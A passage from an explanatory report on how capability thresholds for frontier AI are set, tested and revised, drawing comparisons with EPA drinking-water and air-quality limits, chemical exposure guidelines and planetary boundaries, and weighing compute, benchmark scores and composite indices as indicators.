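# Capability Thresholds for Frontier AI: How Measurable Limits Are Set, Justified, Tested and Revised

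## Capability thresholds and the parts of a standard built on them

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI capability at which a model's developer must take specified actions, such as adding safeguards, withholding release or stopping development. A typical threshold requires the developer to have protections running before the public gets access to a model that can give real help to someone with an undergraduate science degree in making a biological weapon. AI companies began publishing such thresholds in 2023.

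The thresholds apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet built. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft letters, write software and answer questions about chemistry. Since 1 January 2026, a California statute, SB 53, has placed duties on the developers of "frontier models", according to a National Law Review guide for businesses. These models are hard to regulate because they are general. A model that becomes competent in chemistry can also become able to help with nerve agents, even if nobody intended it, and the developer learns how far that ability goes by testing the model.

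### Compute, capability and risk

Suppose a licensing authority wants to keep sixteen-year-olds off the more dangerous motorcycles. It could bar them from any motorcycle with an engine larger than 50 cubic centimetres. An inspector can check engine size by reading a plate, but a good mechanic can make a small engine go fast. The authority could instead bar them from any motorcycle able to exceed 45 kilometres an hour, but then the inspector needs a test track and a rider willing to ride at full throttle. Or it could bar them from any motorcycle on which a young rider's yearly chance of death is above one in ten thousand. That rule addresses the authority's actual concern, but no inspector could apply it by examining the motorcycle alone, because the risk also depends on the rider and the roads.

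A compute threshold is like a limit on a vehicle's engine size, a capability threshold is like a limit on its top speed, and a risk threshold is like a limit on the deaths it causes.

A compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations (ten million billion billion), and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting requirement at 10^26. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes both as proxies for capability. Models trained with more computation have so far tended to be more capable. But according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from an industry body, better algorithms may let developers build high-risk systems with less computation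 than once thought necessary, while a strict cut-off gives evaluators too many large models to test that can do nothing dangerous. The brief recommends using compute as a first filter at most.

A risk threshold is the largest acceptable probability of a harm of stated severity. Aviation regulators set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, which they can do because they have data on past failures and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have no such record, and the most important failures may be of kinds nobody has seen. Risk also depends on things outside the model. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) assume in their calculations that the same model causes less expected harm when the developer vets its users, and may cause more when anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. A model can therefore cross a risk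 threshold without any change in its capabilities.

Capability thresholds sit between risk thresholds and compute thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a system able to provide clear instructions for synthesizing a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Testers can check for that ability directly, which they cannot do for a probability of mass death, and its presence is better evidence of danger than a count of arithmetic operations. The Forum's brief calls this an effective compromise and reports that capability thresholds had become the most common type by early 2025. But setting one depends on a prior judgement that a model with this ability, left without safeguards, makes the risk unacceptable. That judgement is easy to overlook once the threshold is written down, and most disputes about where a threshold belongs are about that judgement.

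Companies label their thresholds differently. Meta calls its thresholds "risk thresholds", but none of them is a probability, so in the vocabulary used here they are closer to capability thresholds. Meta starts from outcomes it wants to prevent, lists the threat scenarios that could produce them, and asks whether a model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) distinguishes Meta's framework from the others because of this approach.

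### The if-then form

Whatever the label, the duty is nearly always conditional. If a model can do X, then safeguards Y must be in place before Z. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these "if-then commitments". In its example, the developer commits to adding stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices to create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

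The specimen doesn't say when safeguards must be in place, and the timing matters. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, sets two deadlines in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model at the level it calls High needs safeguards before deployment, and a model at the level it calls Critical also needs them during development. The earlier deadline makes sense if a model can do harm before customers use it. For example, a thief could copy the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, or the company's own staff could put an unsafe system to work.

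Capability thresholds appeal partly because people who disagree about nearly everything else can agree on them. A manager who expects dangerous models next year and one who expects them in 2050 can make the same commitment, because it requires little until a model reaches the threshold. It also helps to write the commitment early, because protections against weapons misuse and advanced cyberattacks can take a long time to build, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. A company that waits until it has a dangerous model will have to weigh safety against releasing a product it has already built.

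This feature is also a weakness, because the company makes the promise long before it has to bear the burden of keeping it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has conceded this problem in its own earlier policy. Anthropic argued that it had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. An if-then rule depends on the honesty and skill of whoever decides whether its condition has been met, and at present that is mostly the company itself.

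### Seven working parts

A usable standard has seven parts, not just the if-then sentence. A speed limit on a street past a school has all seven.

| Part | What it is | On the street |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | The measurable quantity that stands in for the thing the standard is meant to limit | Speed in km/h, standing in for deaths and injuries |
| Value | The level of the indicator at which duties or penalties begin | 30 km/h |
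| Tiers | Ordered bands, each with its own duties or penalties | A fine up to 50 km/h, a driving ban above it |
| Test | The procedure that shows where a given case falls | A calibrated radar gun, with a small allowance for error |
| Statement of basis | The published account of the evidence, reasoning and judgements behind the limit | The council's report on crashes, braking distances and the cost of slower journeys |
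| Revision rule | Who may change the limit, when, and on what evidence | A review every five years, or after a fatal crash |
| Consequence | What happens on a breach, and who makes it happen | The police issue the fine; a court imposes the ban |

A pedestrian is in more danger from a car at 32 kilometres an hour than at 28, and in more danger at 28 than at 24. The physics of braking gives no reason to set the limit at exactly 30, so the council has to choose where to set it. It may also include a safety margin. If its engineers think the danger becomes intolerable at 40, a limit of 30 leaves ten kilometres an hour to allow for bad measurements and bad drivers.

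Police enforce a speed limit by measuring how fast a driver is going, but a developer testing a model against a capability threshold has to find out the most the model can do. Testers use prompting, tools and training to bring out its full ability, a process called elicitation. If they do this badly, the model can score below a threshold that it has in fact crossed.

Existing company policies contain these parts to very different degrees. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, covers the twelve policies public in December 2025. Nine contain capability thresholds. Most of these thresholds are set in words rather than numbers, and at least one company, Microsoft, does this deliberately because qualitative thresholds stay flexible while the science is young. The developers xAI and Magic rely much more on benchmark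 scores. METR also quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires companies that sign it to define at least one tier that their model has not yet reached. This requirement is useful because nobody knows the upper limit of AI capabilities, and a scale that ends at today's level gives no guidance on what to do next year.

The policies cover testing less consistently. Nine address how often the company will evaluate its models, but only seven commit it to eliciting the models' full abilities. Anterola and colleagues complain that the tests are often internal and proprietary, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. They criticize the statement of basis more harshly, arguing that the companies set their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification.

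All twelve policies have a procedure for updates, and companies use it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from v1.0 in September 2023 to v3.4, four of them dated between February and May 2026. Only nine policies have conditions for halting deployment and eight have conditions for halting development, so at least three companies published a safety policy without stating any circumstance in which they would hold back a release. These counts also make the policies look somewhat better than they are, because METR recorded whether an element was present and did not grade its quality. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) did grade the policies, and found that a company that adopted every leading practice among its peers would score 54 per cent, three times the current median. Much of the problem was that commitments were too vague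 for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them.

### From one policy to twelve

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. It paired capability levels with required protections, which the company called AI Safety Levels, and committed the company to pause if the protections were not ready in time. OpenAI followed in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Magic in July 2024. When *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* appeared in September 2024, only these four companies had published such policies.

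The use of capability thresholds widened with the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. The signatories promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. If they could not keep risks below those thresholds, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). They were to publish their frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025, and more than half of the policies now public date from 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

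The count has not changed since. METR counted twelve companies in December 2025, and Williams and Freund gave the same number in March 2026. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running index, lists six signatories that have published nothing, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, and two more, IBM and Samsung, whose documents cover other matters. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed. According to Williams and Freund, the laws that build on the company documents include California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

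For the first year or so, the thresholds described models that did not exist yet, so vague wording did little damage. That changed in 2025, when several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings or that they could not rule out that a threshold had been crossed (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met one of its own thresholds, on the speed of AI research. Twelve days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common limits that no developer would cross until monitoring and safety methods had caught up (*OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, 2026). A company that meets a threshold it set for itself bears the burden alone, and Anterola and colleagues argue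 that it will feel pressure to match any rival with a weaker or vaguer threshold. Common limits would relieve that pressure, provided the companies can first agree on what to measure.

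## How environmental regulators set limits

Environmental agencies have argued since the 1970s about what to measure and where to set limits, and they usually have to decide on poor evidence. Toxicologists can't give people harmful doses of a chemical to see what happens, and few chemicals become harmful at a sharp threshold. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has still set binding limits on about ninety contaminants in drinking water. It derives a limit from experimental results through a fixed series of steps, and nearly every step requires a choice that the evidence alone doesn't settle.

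### From an experiment to a safe dose

The steps produce a reference dose (RfD), an estimate of how much of a chemical a person can take in every day without an appreciable risk of harm. Toxicologists state it per kilogram of body weight so that one figure can apply to people of different sizes.

Regulators begin with the critical effect, the harm that appears at the lowest dose. If a solvent damages the liver at 50 milligrams per kilogram a day and the kidneys at 5, they base the limit on kidney damage, because a limit that protects the kidneys also protects the liver.

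Next they need dose-response data, which show how the harm grows as the dose rises. A typical study gives several groups of rats different daily doses and leaves one group unexposed. The highest dose at which the rats do no worse than the unexposed group is the no-observed-adverse-effect level. A study with only ten rats in each group will probably miss the harm from a dose that affects one rat in twenty, so small studies tend to put this level higher than large ones do. Poor elicitation in AI testing can similarly miss a dangerous capability and make a model look safer than it is.

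A benchmark dose avoids some of this. A statistician fits a curve through the results from all the groups, picks a size of effect, such as harm to an extra 10 per cent of the rats, and reads off the dose that produces it. Regulators usually use the lower end of that dose's confidence interval, the range of values consistent with the data. A small study gives a wide interval, so weak evidence makes the limit stricter instead of looser.

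Either figure can serve as the point of departure, the dose from which the agency works downwards. It then divides:

**RfD = point of departure / (product of uncertainty factors)**

Each uncertainty factor stands for a gap between what the experimenters studied and what the agency wants to know. The usual factors are 10 for differences between animals and people and another 10 for differences among people. The agency can add more if the study was short, if even its lowest dose did harm, or if whole kinds of study are missing. Where it knows enough to narrow a gap, it uses 3 instead of 10. Since 3 is roughly the square root of 10, two of these smaller factors count as one full factor of 10. Suppose 2 milligrams of the solvent did not harm the rats' kidneys. Dividing by both usual factors of 10 gives a reference dose of 0.02 milligrams.

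The factors of ten are conventions. Two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration proposed a hundredfold margin for food additives in the 1950s as a rule of thumb, and later research has mostly helped identify when a smaller or larger factor is appropriate. The convention is still useful in practice because anyone who thinks a limit is too strict or too lax can see which gaps the agency allowed for, and by how much, and can dispute those choices.

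### Perchlorate, worked twice

Perchlorate, a salt used in rocket fuel and fireworks, seeps into groundwater. It reduces the thyroid gland's uptake of iodide, which the gland needs to make hormones. A fetus needs those hormones for its brain to develop.

In a 2002 study, Greer and colleagues gave healthy adults perchlorate for two weeks and measured how much iodide their thyroids took up. At 0.5 milligrams per kilogram a day, uptake fell by about two-thirds. At 0.02 it fell by about 16 per cent, and at 0.007 by less than 2 per cent, too little to tell from chance. EPA took 0.007 as the point of departure in 2005. It needed no factor for the step from animals, because the subjects were people, and it applied a factor of 10 for differences among them:

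**0.007 / 10 = 0.0007 milligrams per kilogram a day**

EPA made a cautious choice before applying any uncertainty factor, because it started from lower iodide uptake, which isn't itself an injury. Its *National Primary Drinking Water Regulation for Perchlorate* (2026) describes lower uptake as a biochemical precursor, a change that comes before the harm.

A water company can't measure its customers' doses, so the reference dose has to become a concentration. The calculation multiplies the dose by a person's weight, sets aside a share for perchlorate in food, and divides by the water that the person drinks. For a pregnant woman EPA assumed 70 kilograms, two litres a day and 62 per cent of the dose left over for water:

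**0.0007 × 70 × 0.62 / 2 = 0.015 milligrams per litre**

That is 15 micrograms per litre, and EPA published it in 2008 as advice without legal force.

In 2013, EPA's scientific advisers told the agency to model the injury instead of the precursor. EPA built a two-step model. The first step predicts how far a given dose lowers a thyroid hormone in an iodine-deficient woman early in pregnancy. The second uses data on about 3,600 mothers and their children to predict how that drop affects the child's IQ. In January 2026, the agency used this model to propose a new health-based level.

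| Step | 2005–2008 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Critical effect | Lower iodide uptake in healthy adults | Loss of one IQ point in the children of iodine-deficient women |
| Point of departure (micrograms per kg a day) | 7 | 3.1 |
| Uncertainty factor | 10 | 3 |
| Reference dose (micrograms per kg a day) | 0.7 | 1 |
| Share of the dose left for water | 62% | 80% |
| Level in water (micrograms per litre) | 15 | 20 |

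The reference dose went up even though the point of departure fell by more than half, because EPA replaced a factor of 10 with a factor of 3. At a water intake of 0.0354 litres per kilogram a day, the new reference dose corresponds to about 22.6 micrograms per litre, which EPA rounds to one significant figure, giving 20.

The choice of one IQ point mattered more. In 2019 EPA used a loss of two points, which gave a limit of 56 micrograms per litre, and calculated that one point would give 18 and three would give 90. No study can establish how many IQ points a child may acceptably lose. EPA defends one point partly by arguing that its data can't resolve a smaller loss, so the precision of the data partly determines the limit.

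The choice of which people to protect can change the limit just as much. In 2009 EPA considered applying the old reference dose directly to infants and young children, who drink more water for their size. That lowered the perchlorate level to 4 micrograms per litre and raised the estimate of people at risk from 2 million to as many as 16 million. Based on those figures, EPA decided in 2011 that it should regulate perchlorate.

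EPA (2026) summarises a public hearing on the new proposal, at which one commenter objected that the levels under discussion, up to 80 micrograms per litre, are all below any no-effect level in controlled human studies. This is true for the 2002 study, which had a no-effect level of 7 micrograms per kilogram a day. A woman who drinks the assumed amount of water at 80 micrograms per litre takes in about 2.8 micrograms per kilogram a day. The commenter added that some of the human studies covered sensitive groups. But no one will run a trial that gives perchlorate to iodine-deficient women in early pregnancy, so the agency has to rely on a model for the people the proposal is meant to protect. The uncertainty factor is meant to cover this gap in the evidence, and the underlying disagreement between the commenter and the agency is about how large the gap is.

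### Health goals and enforceable limits

The figure of 20 micrograms per litre is a goal, so a water company can exceed it without breaking the law. US drinking-water law requires EPA to set both a health goal and an enforceable limit. The goal is the level at which no known or anticipated harm occurs, with an adequate margin of safety. The limit must be as close to the goal as is feasible with the best available treatment, taking cost into account. If EPA finds that the benefits of that limit don't justify the costs, it may set a looser one.

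EPA's enforceable limit for arsenic in drinking water is far above its health goal. The goal is zero, because arsenic causes cancer and EPA assumes that no dose is free of risk, but no utility can deliver water with no arsenic. When EPA revised the limit in 2001, it judged that large utilities could feasibly reach 3 micrograms per litre, but that the benefits at that level didn't justify the cost. It lowered the limit from 50 micrograms per litre to 10.

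The assumption behind the zero, that risk falls in proportion to dose all the way down, is disputed. The rival view is that the risk disappears below some dose. Experiments can rarely settle the question because the effects at low doses are too small to detect. The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* describes the same dispute over radiation, where US regulators have long assumed proportional risk. An executive order of May 2025 told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider that assumption and to adopt fixed limits within eighteen months. The essay objects that the order cited no new evidence. If that is correct, the likely limits changed because the default assumption did.

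EPA is asking for comment on enforceable perchlorate limits of 20, 40 and 80 micrograms per litre. At a 3 per cent discount rate, it estimates that a limit of 20 would cost $16.1 million a year and bring $8.3 million in benefits, while a limit of 80 would cost $8.6 million and bring $5.3 million. The agency estimates that costs would exceed benefits at all three limits, but it is proposing one because a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that it couldn't reverse its decision to regulate. EPA expects fewer than one water system in a thousand to exceed the proposed limits, according to The Independent's *EPA says it will propose drinking water limit for perchlorate*. The Natural Resources Defense Council, the environmental group that sued, considers the contamination significant and widespread. EPA must sign a final rule by 21 May 2027.

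The agency published two numbers for arsenic, so anyone can see that the limit of 10 is a compromise and roughly how much the agency gave up. Companies usually publish a single level for a capability threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether a company chose it because models become dangerous at that point or because safeguards at a lower level would have cost too much.

### What a number for clean air has to specify

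Air quality changes by the hour, which makes air harder to regulate than tap water in one respect. A US air quality standard therefore has four elements: an indicator, a level, an averaging time (the period over which inspectors average their measurements) and a form (the statistic they compare with the level).

For fine particles the indicator is PM2.5, the mass of particles no more than 2.5 micrometres across in a cubic metre of air. These are small enough to travel deep into the lungs. EPA has two main health standards for them:

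| Element | Annual standard | Daily standard |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | PM2.5 | PM2.5 |
| Averaging time | One year | 24 hours |
| Form | Mean of three yearly averages | 98th percentile of the year's daily values, averaged over three years |
| Level (micrograms per cubic metre) | 9.0 | 35 |

The agency lowered the annual level from 12 to 9.0 in 2024 without considering cost, which the law bars it from doing. The federal appeals court in Washington has since upheld the new standard, according to a headline on the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water* page.

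In a hypothetical valley town, the air holds 6 micrograms per cubic metre on most days, but smoke from wood stoves raises it to 120 on seven days each winter, more than three times the daily standard. The town still meets both standards because its yearly average is about 8.2 and the 98th percentile of 365 daily values is the eighth highest, which is an ordinary day at 6. With one more smoky day each winter, the yearly average would rise only to 8.5, but the eighth-highest day would be a smoky one, so the figure used for the daily standard would jump from 6 to 120.

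How strict a limit of 35 micrograms is depends on its form. The limit would be far stricter if it applied to the single worst day of the year, and it would permit filthy air all year round if it applied to the yearly average. EPA chose a percentile partly so that a few freak days wouldn't decide whether a city had broken the law. As a result, a city can have several very bad days a year without breaking it.

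A developer who writes that duties begin when a model scores 60 per cent on a set of virology questions has specified an indicator and a level. The developer also has to specify whether the model gets one attempt at each question or ten, and whether testers count the best attempt or the average. These choices correspond to the averaging time and form in an environmental standard, and they can determine whether the same model reaches the threshold.

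### Limits by severity and time

US toxicologists developed the Acute Exposure Guideline Levels (AEGLs) for emergencies such as chemical spills, rather than for lifetime exposures such as drinking tap water. If a tank car of chlorine ruptures near a town, the fire chief needs to know who must leave and how soon. AEGLs are guidance for emergency planners, not legal limits. They give each chemical three levels of severity at each of five exposure times.

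Above AEGL-1, people may feel notable discomfort or irritation that passes when the exposure ends. Above AEGL-2, they may suffer serious or lasting injury, or lose the ability to escape. Above AEGL-3, they may die. All three apply to the general public, including children and people with asthma. These are the values for chlorine, in parts per million of air:

| Level | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 8 hours |
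|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGL-1 (discomfort) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AEGL-2 (lasting injury) | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| AEGL-3 (death) | 50 | 28 | 20 | 10 | 7.1 |

In the bottom row, the concentration squared times the minutes of exposure is about 24,000 in every column (20 × 20 × 60, for instance, or 10 × 10 × 240). Toxicologists write this rule as Cⁿ × t = k, where C is the concentration, t the time and k a constant. For chlorine n is 2, so halving the concentration lets a person survive four times as long. Toxicologists use the rule to calculate limits for exposure times that nobody has tested. The top row doesn't change with time, because mild irritation depends on the concentration of the gas and hardly on how long people breathe it.

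A reading of 1.5 parts per million can therefore call for different responses, depending on how long people are exposed. A half-hour exposure falls between the thresholds for discomfort and lasting injury. A four-hour exposure exceeds AEGL-2, the threshold for lasting injury, and the chief should have moved people out long before then. A planner who knew only the concentration might wait too long.

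The severities are defined by what happens to people, so a planner knows what each level is for without knowing toxicology. The same design would suit AI tiers, but a developer would have to know which injuries a given ability leads to. For chlorine, that knowledge came from animal experiments, volunteer studies and real accidents.

### Limits for a whole planet

Environmental limits can protect a single person, as a reference dose does, or a region, as an air standard does. In 2009 a group of scientists led by Johan Rockström of the Stockholm Resilience Centre proposed limits for the whole Earth, which they called planetary boundaries. According to Legal Planet's *How useful are “planetary boundaries”?* (2009), they treated the fairly stable conditions of the Holocene, roughly the last 12,000 years, as the safe range for humanity, and feared that leaving it might set off irreversible change.

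The planetary boundaries framework covers nine processes, including climate change, ocean acidification and the loss of species. For each one, scientists choose a control variable, a measurable quantity that indicates the state of the process, and set a boundary on it, as the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Boundaries* describes. One control variable for climate change is the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. Current versions of the framework set its boundary at 350 parts per million, the cautious end of a zone of uncertainty that extends to 450. The danger grows within this zone, but nobody can say where a drastic change would begin. The high-risk zone starts above 450. The air now holds more than 420 parts per million, so the world is past the boundary and inside the zone of uncertainty. By 2025 human activity had crossed seven of the nine boundaries,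 according to a chart by the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group (2026).

Placing the boundary at the near end of the zone creates a safety margin, as an uncertainty factor does. The size of this margin depends on how much scientists know about the process, whereas a factor of 10 is the same for every chemical. Better research could narrow the zone and move the boundary up or down.

The main scientific objection is that some of the nine processes may have no global tipping point. Ice sheets may collapse past a certain temperature, but clearing forests does its damage locally, and no one has found a worldwide total of cleared land at which the Earth suddenly changes state. A single global number for such a process may seem more precise than it is, and may make anyone still under it feel safe when they aren't. Kelman, a professor at University College London, argues more broadly that fixed boundaries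 can't represent the changing interaction between societies and their environment, and that weaknesses in the science may distract people from the underlying problems.

The framework's developers answer that a boundary was always meant to mark where the risk of large changes starts to rise substantially, not a tipping point, and that knowledge of tipping points informs only some boundaries. This is a fair answer to the charge of bad science, but it implies that where no tipping point exists, the boundary's position depends on how much risk people will accept, as with a one-point loss of IQ. The scientists who draw the boundary are then making that choice on behalf of everyone else.

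### Proposals to carry these methods over to AI

Few writers have proposed using environmental regulators' methods for AI. Most of those few adopt the regulators' vocabulary or the way they organise their work, but not their calculations.

*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* makes the fullest argument for the comparison. It draws on a 1983 report by the US National Research Council, known as the Red Book, which Congress wanted because federal agencies were producing very different estimates of risk from the same studies. The Red Book divided assessing a chemical into four stages: identifying the hazard, relating dose to response, estimating exposure, and characterising the risk. It also separated risk assessment (estimating how large a risk is and how certain that estimate is) from risk management (deciding what to do about it). When the same people do both, they may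 shape the assessment to suit the policy, or present a policy as if science had dictated it.

She sees this happening in AI already. When a developer concludes that a model is fit for release, outsiders often can't tell how far the choice of test determined that conclusion in advance. She proposes that companies and governments state the risk they are willing to accept separately from their measurements. She also reports that EPA's deputy administrator has told staff to stop using assessments from the agency's central chemical-risk programme, which produced the 2005 reference dose for perchlorate, and to leave the work to the policy offices. A memo can evidently undo an arrangement that has lasted forty years, so an AI company's promise to keep its assessors independent would be weak protection on its own.

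Her essay also gives the case against relying on measurement. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader thought that ever finer risk assessment would become a permanent excuse for delay. EPA's handling of perchlorate partly supports his view. The agency decided to regulate the chemical in 2011 and the law required a proposal within two years, but in 2026 the country still has no federal limit. EPA would reply that the extra years of modelling showed the problem was smaller than it had thought. Even if that is true, AI developers could not wait fifteen years for an answer, because they release new models every few months.

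*Silicon Boundaries*, a joint project of the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group and Theia Finance Labs, borrows more directly from planetary boundaries. It applies the idea of a safe operating space to AI and sets out 45 boundaries in nine categories, from political stability to mental health. A society crosses a boundary when the harm that AI does to its stability outweighs the benefits. The safe space also has a lower limit, because using too little AI means forgoing benefits. The researchers acknowledge a large difference from planetary boundaries, which is that the physics of ice sheets is fixed, whereas a society can move its own boundaries by training people and strengthening its institutions, or by neglecting them. They are still working out the thresholds and indicators, so the framework can't yet be used to determine whether a boundary has been crossed. The boundaries also limit AI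 use across a whole society, and a single model could be dangerous long before a society reaches one.

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) stays closer to the original science and proposes the heat given off by AI's computers as a tenth planetary boundary. Heat can be measured directly, unlike social stability, but it depends on how much hardware is running and is almost no guide to what the models can do.

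Other AI proposals resemble environmental practice without drawing on it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, by Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), suggests comparing the threshold with the upper end of the confidence interval for uplift, which is how much having the model improves a person's success at a task. This has the same effect as using a benchmark dose, because a small or noisy trial makes the developer act sooner. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* puts a system in the highest tier indicated by any of four criteria, much as a toxicologist bases a limit on the organ that fails at the lowest dose.

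Such parallels call for caution. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account on the OECD's website of discussions tied to the AI Action Summit, has a section headed "Beware the analogy" about precise limits in aviation and nuclear power. The forever-chemicals essay also acknowledges limits to its own analogy. The list of chemicals is reasonably finite, while developers keep producing new models, and a small change to a model can alter how safe it is. A 2002 result on perchlorate is still worth debating in 2026 because the substance is the same one Greer's volunteers swallowed.

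The reference dose is also hard to adapt to AI because it depends on division. Half a dose of perchlorate contains half as many molecules, but it isn't clear what half of an ability to guide a novice through making a nerve agent would be, and a model that scores 40 per cent on a chemistry exam isn't half as dangerous as one that scores 80. A developer could still have its duties take effect well below the capability level it fears, but to say how far below, it would need an indicator on which differences in score reflect the size of differences in capability.

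## Which quantity to measure: compute, benchmark scores or prediction error

An indicator for AI has to track the danger closely, as PM2.5 does for dirty air, so that a model with a higher reading is more dangerous. The reading has to be available before any harm, such as an epidemic, occurs. Readings from different developers have to be comparable, or a common limit will be stricter for some than for others. And a developer shouldn't be able to change the reading without changing the danger.

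Developers can distort test scores in either direction. A company that wants to advertise a high score can train its model on questions like those in the test, while one that wants to stay under a threshold can keep such questions out of training or put little effort into testing. Companies have to make these choices about training and testing anyway, so they can bias a test without anything like the secret software Volkswagen wrote to make its diesel cars run cleaner during emissions tests.

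The main candidates are compute and benchmark scores, which companies and governments already use, and prediction error, which OpenAI proposed in November 2026 as a basis for common limits.

### Compute

Training a model consists mostly of multiplying and adding numbers, so a developer can estimate the total from the size of the model and the amount of text. The model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and a token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Each parameter takes part in about six operations for each token of training text, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it:

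**training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. The developer can check the result by multiplying the number of chips by the peak speed of each chip, the fraction of that speed achieved and the length of the training run.

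Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, and the figure is comparable across companies because an operation is the same thing at each one. A large training run is also hard to hide, because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. A regulator still needs rules on what to count, for instance whether to include the operations another model used to write some of the training text.

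Neither of the well-known figures was based on evidence that models become dangerous at that point. The US executive order's figure of 10^26 operations was above every model known in late 2023, so it would have covered only the next generation. It was a stopgap until the Commerce Department defined better technical conditions. The order also set a figure a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, presumably because its drafters thought the same amount of computation was more dangerous there. The EU's figure of 10^25 was low enough to cover the largest models of the day, including, by outside estimates, GPT-4.

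Better algorithms make both figures less reliable. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026. Differences between companies can be as large as differences between years. Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute* reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told staff in October 2026 that Microsoft had built a stronger base model than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a quarter of the compute. The comparison rested on Microsoft's private tests, and Mint relied on a Business Insider report of the staff meeting. But if a fourfold saving is possible, a model that takes one company 3 × 10^25 operations would take another 7.5 × 10^24, and the EU would presume systemic risk only in the first, though the two models were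 equally able.

A regulator could lower the threshold every year as efficiency improves, but it would need to know how fast that was happening, and the companies it regulates have the best information about this.

Training compute also leaves out the operations a model performs when it answers a question. Since late 2024 the leading models have been reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. With the same training compute, a model uses roughly 500 times as many operations when it writes 50,000 tokens of working as when it writes 100, and it often solves problems that it gets wrong when it answers quickly.

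### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of marking the answers. It is a more direct measure of danger than compute because it shows what the model can do, regardless of how the developer achieved it.

Models now reach top scores on hard benchmarks within months. When the research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved all but one of the 43 problems in a corrected version, and that it then solved the last one. A company whose duties took effect at a score of 50 per cent would have had at most fourteen months to prepare. The benchmark could not then have been used to set a higher threshold, because every stronger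 model would also score about 100 per cent. The set had to be corrected because 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems had errors, and fixing errors can change a score even when the model stays the same.

The same model can also get very different scores on the same day, depending on the harness, the software that connects it to the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. The best score by an AI model at the test's release in March 2026 was about 0.5 per cent. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported two September scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness that the foundation uses for every company's models, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that had features OpenAI designed for managing what the model keeps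 in view as it works.

Whether Astra had crossed a threshold of 80 per cent would depend on the harness. The standard harness is better for comparing companies, but the other is a better guide to danger because a user who wants to do harm will pick whatever software works best. A developer therefore has to give up some comparability to get a good estimate of a model's full ability, and it has to say which of the two it wants before it sees the scores.

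When companies compare their models with rivals, they often use scores from different test set-ups. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* compares that model with Anthropic and OpenAI models on science and coding benchmarks, but takes the rivals' scores from their developers' documents. Such comparisons are probably good enough for customers, but a regulator couldn't base a penalty on them.

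### Composite indices

An index that combines many benchmarks lasts longer than any one of them. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its method resembles the way an examiner can compare pupils who sat different papers, provided that some pupils sat more than one. A statistical model gives each benchmark a difficulty and each AI model a capability, and looks for the values that best explain the scores. In simplified form:

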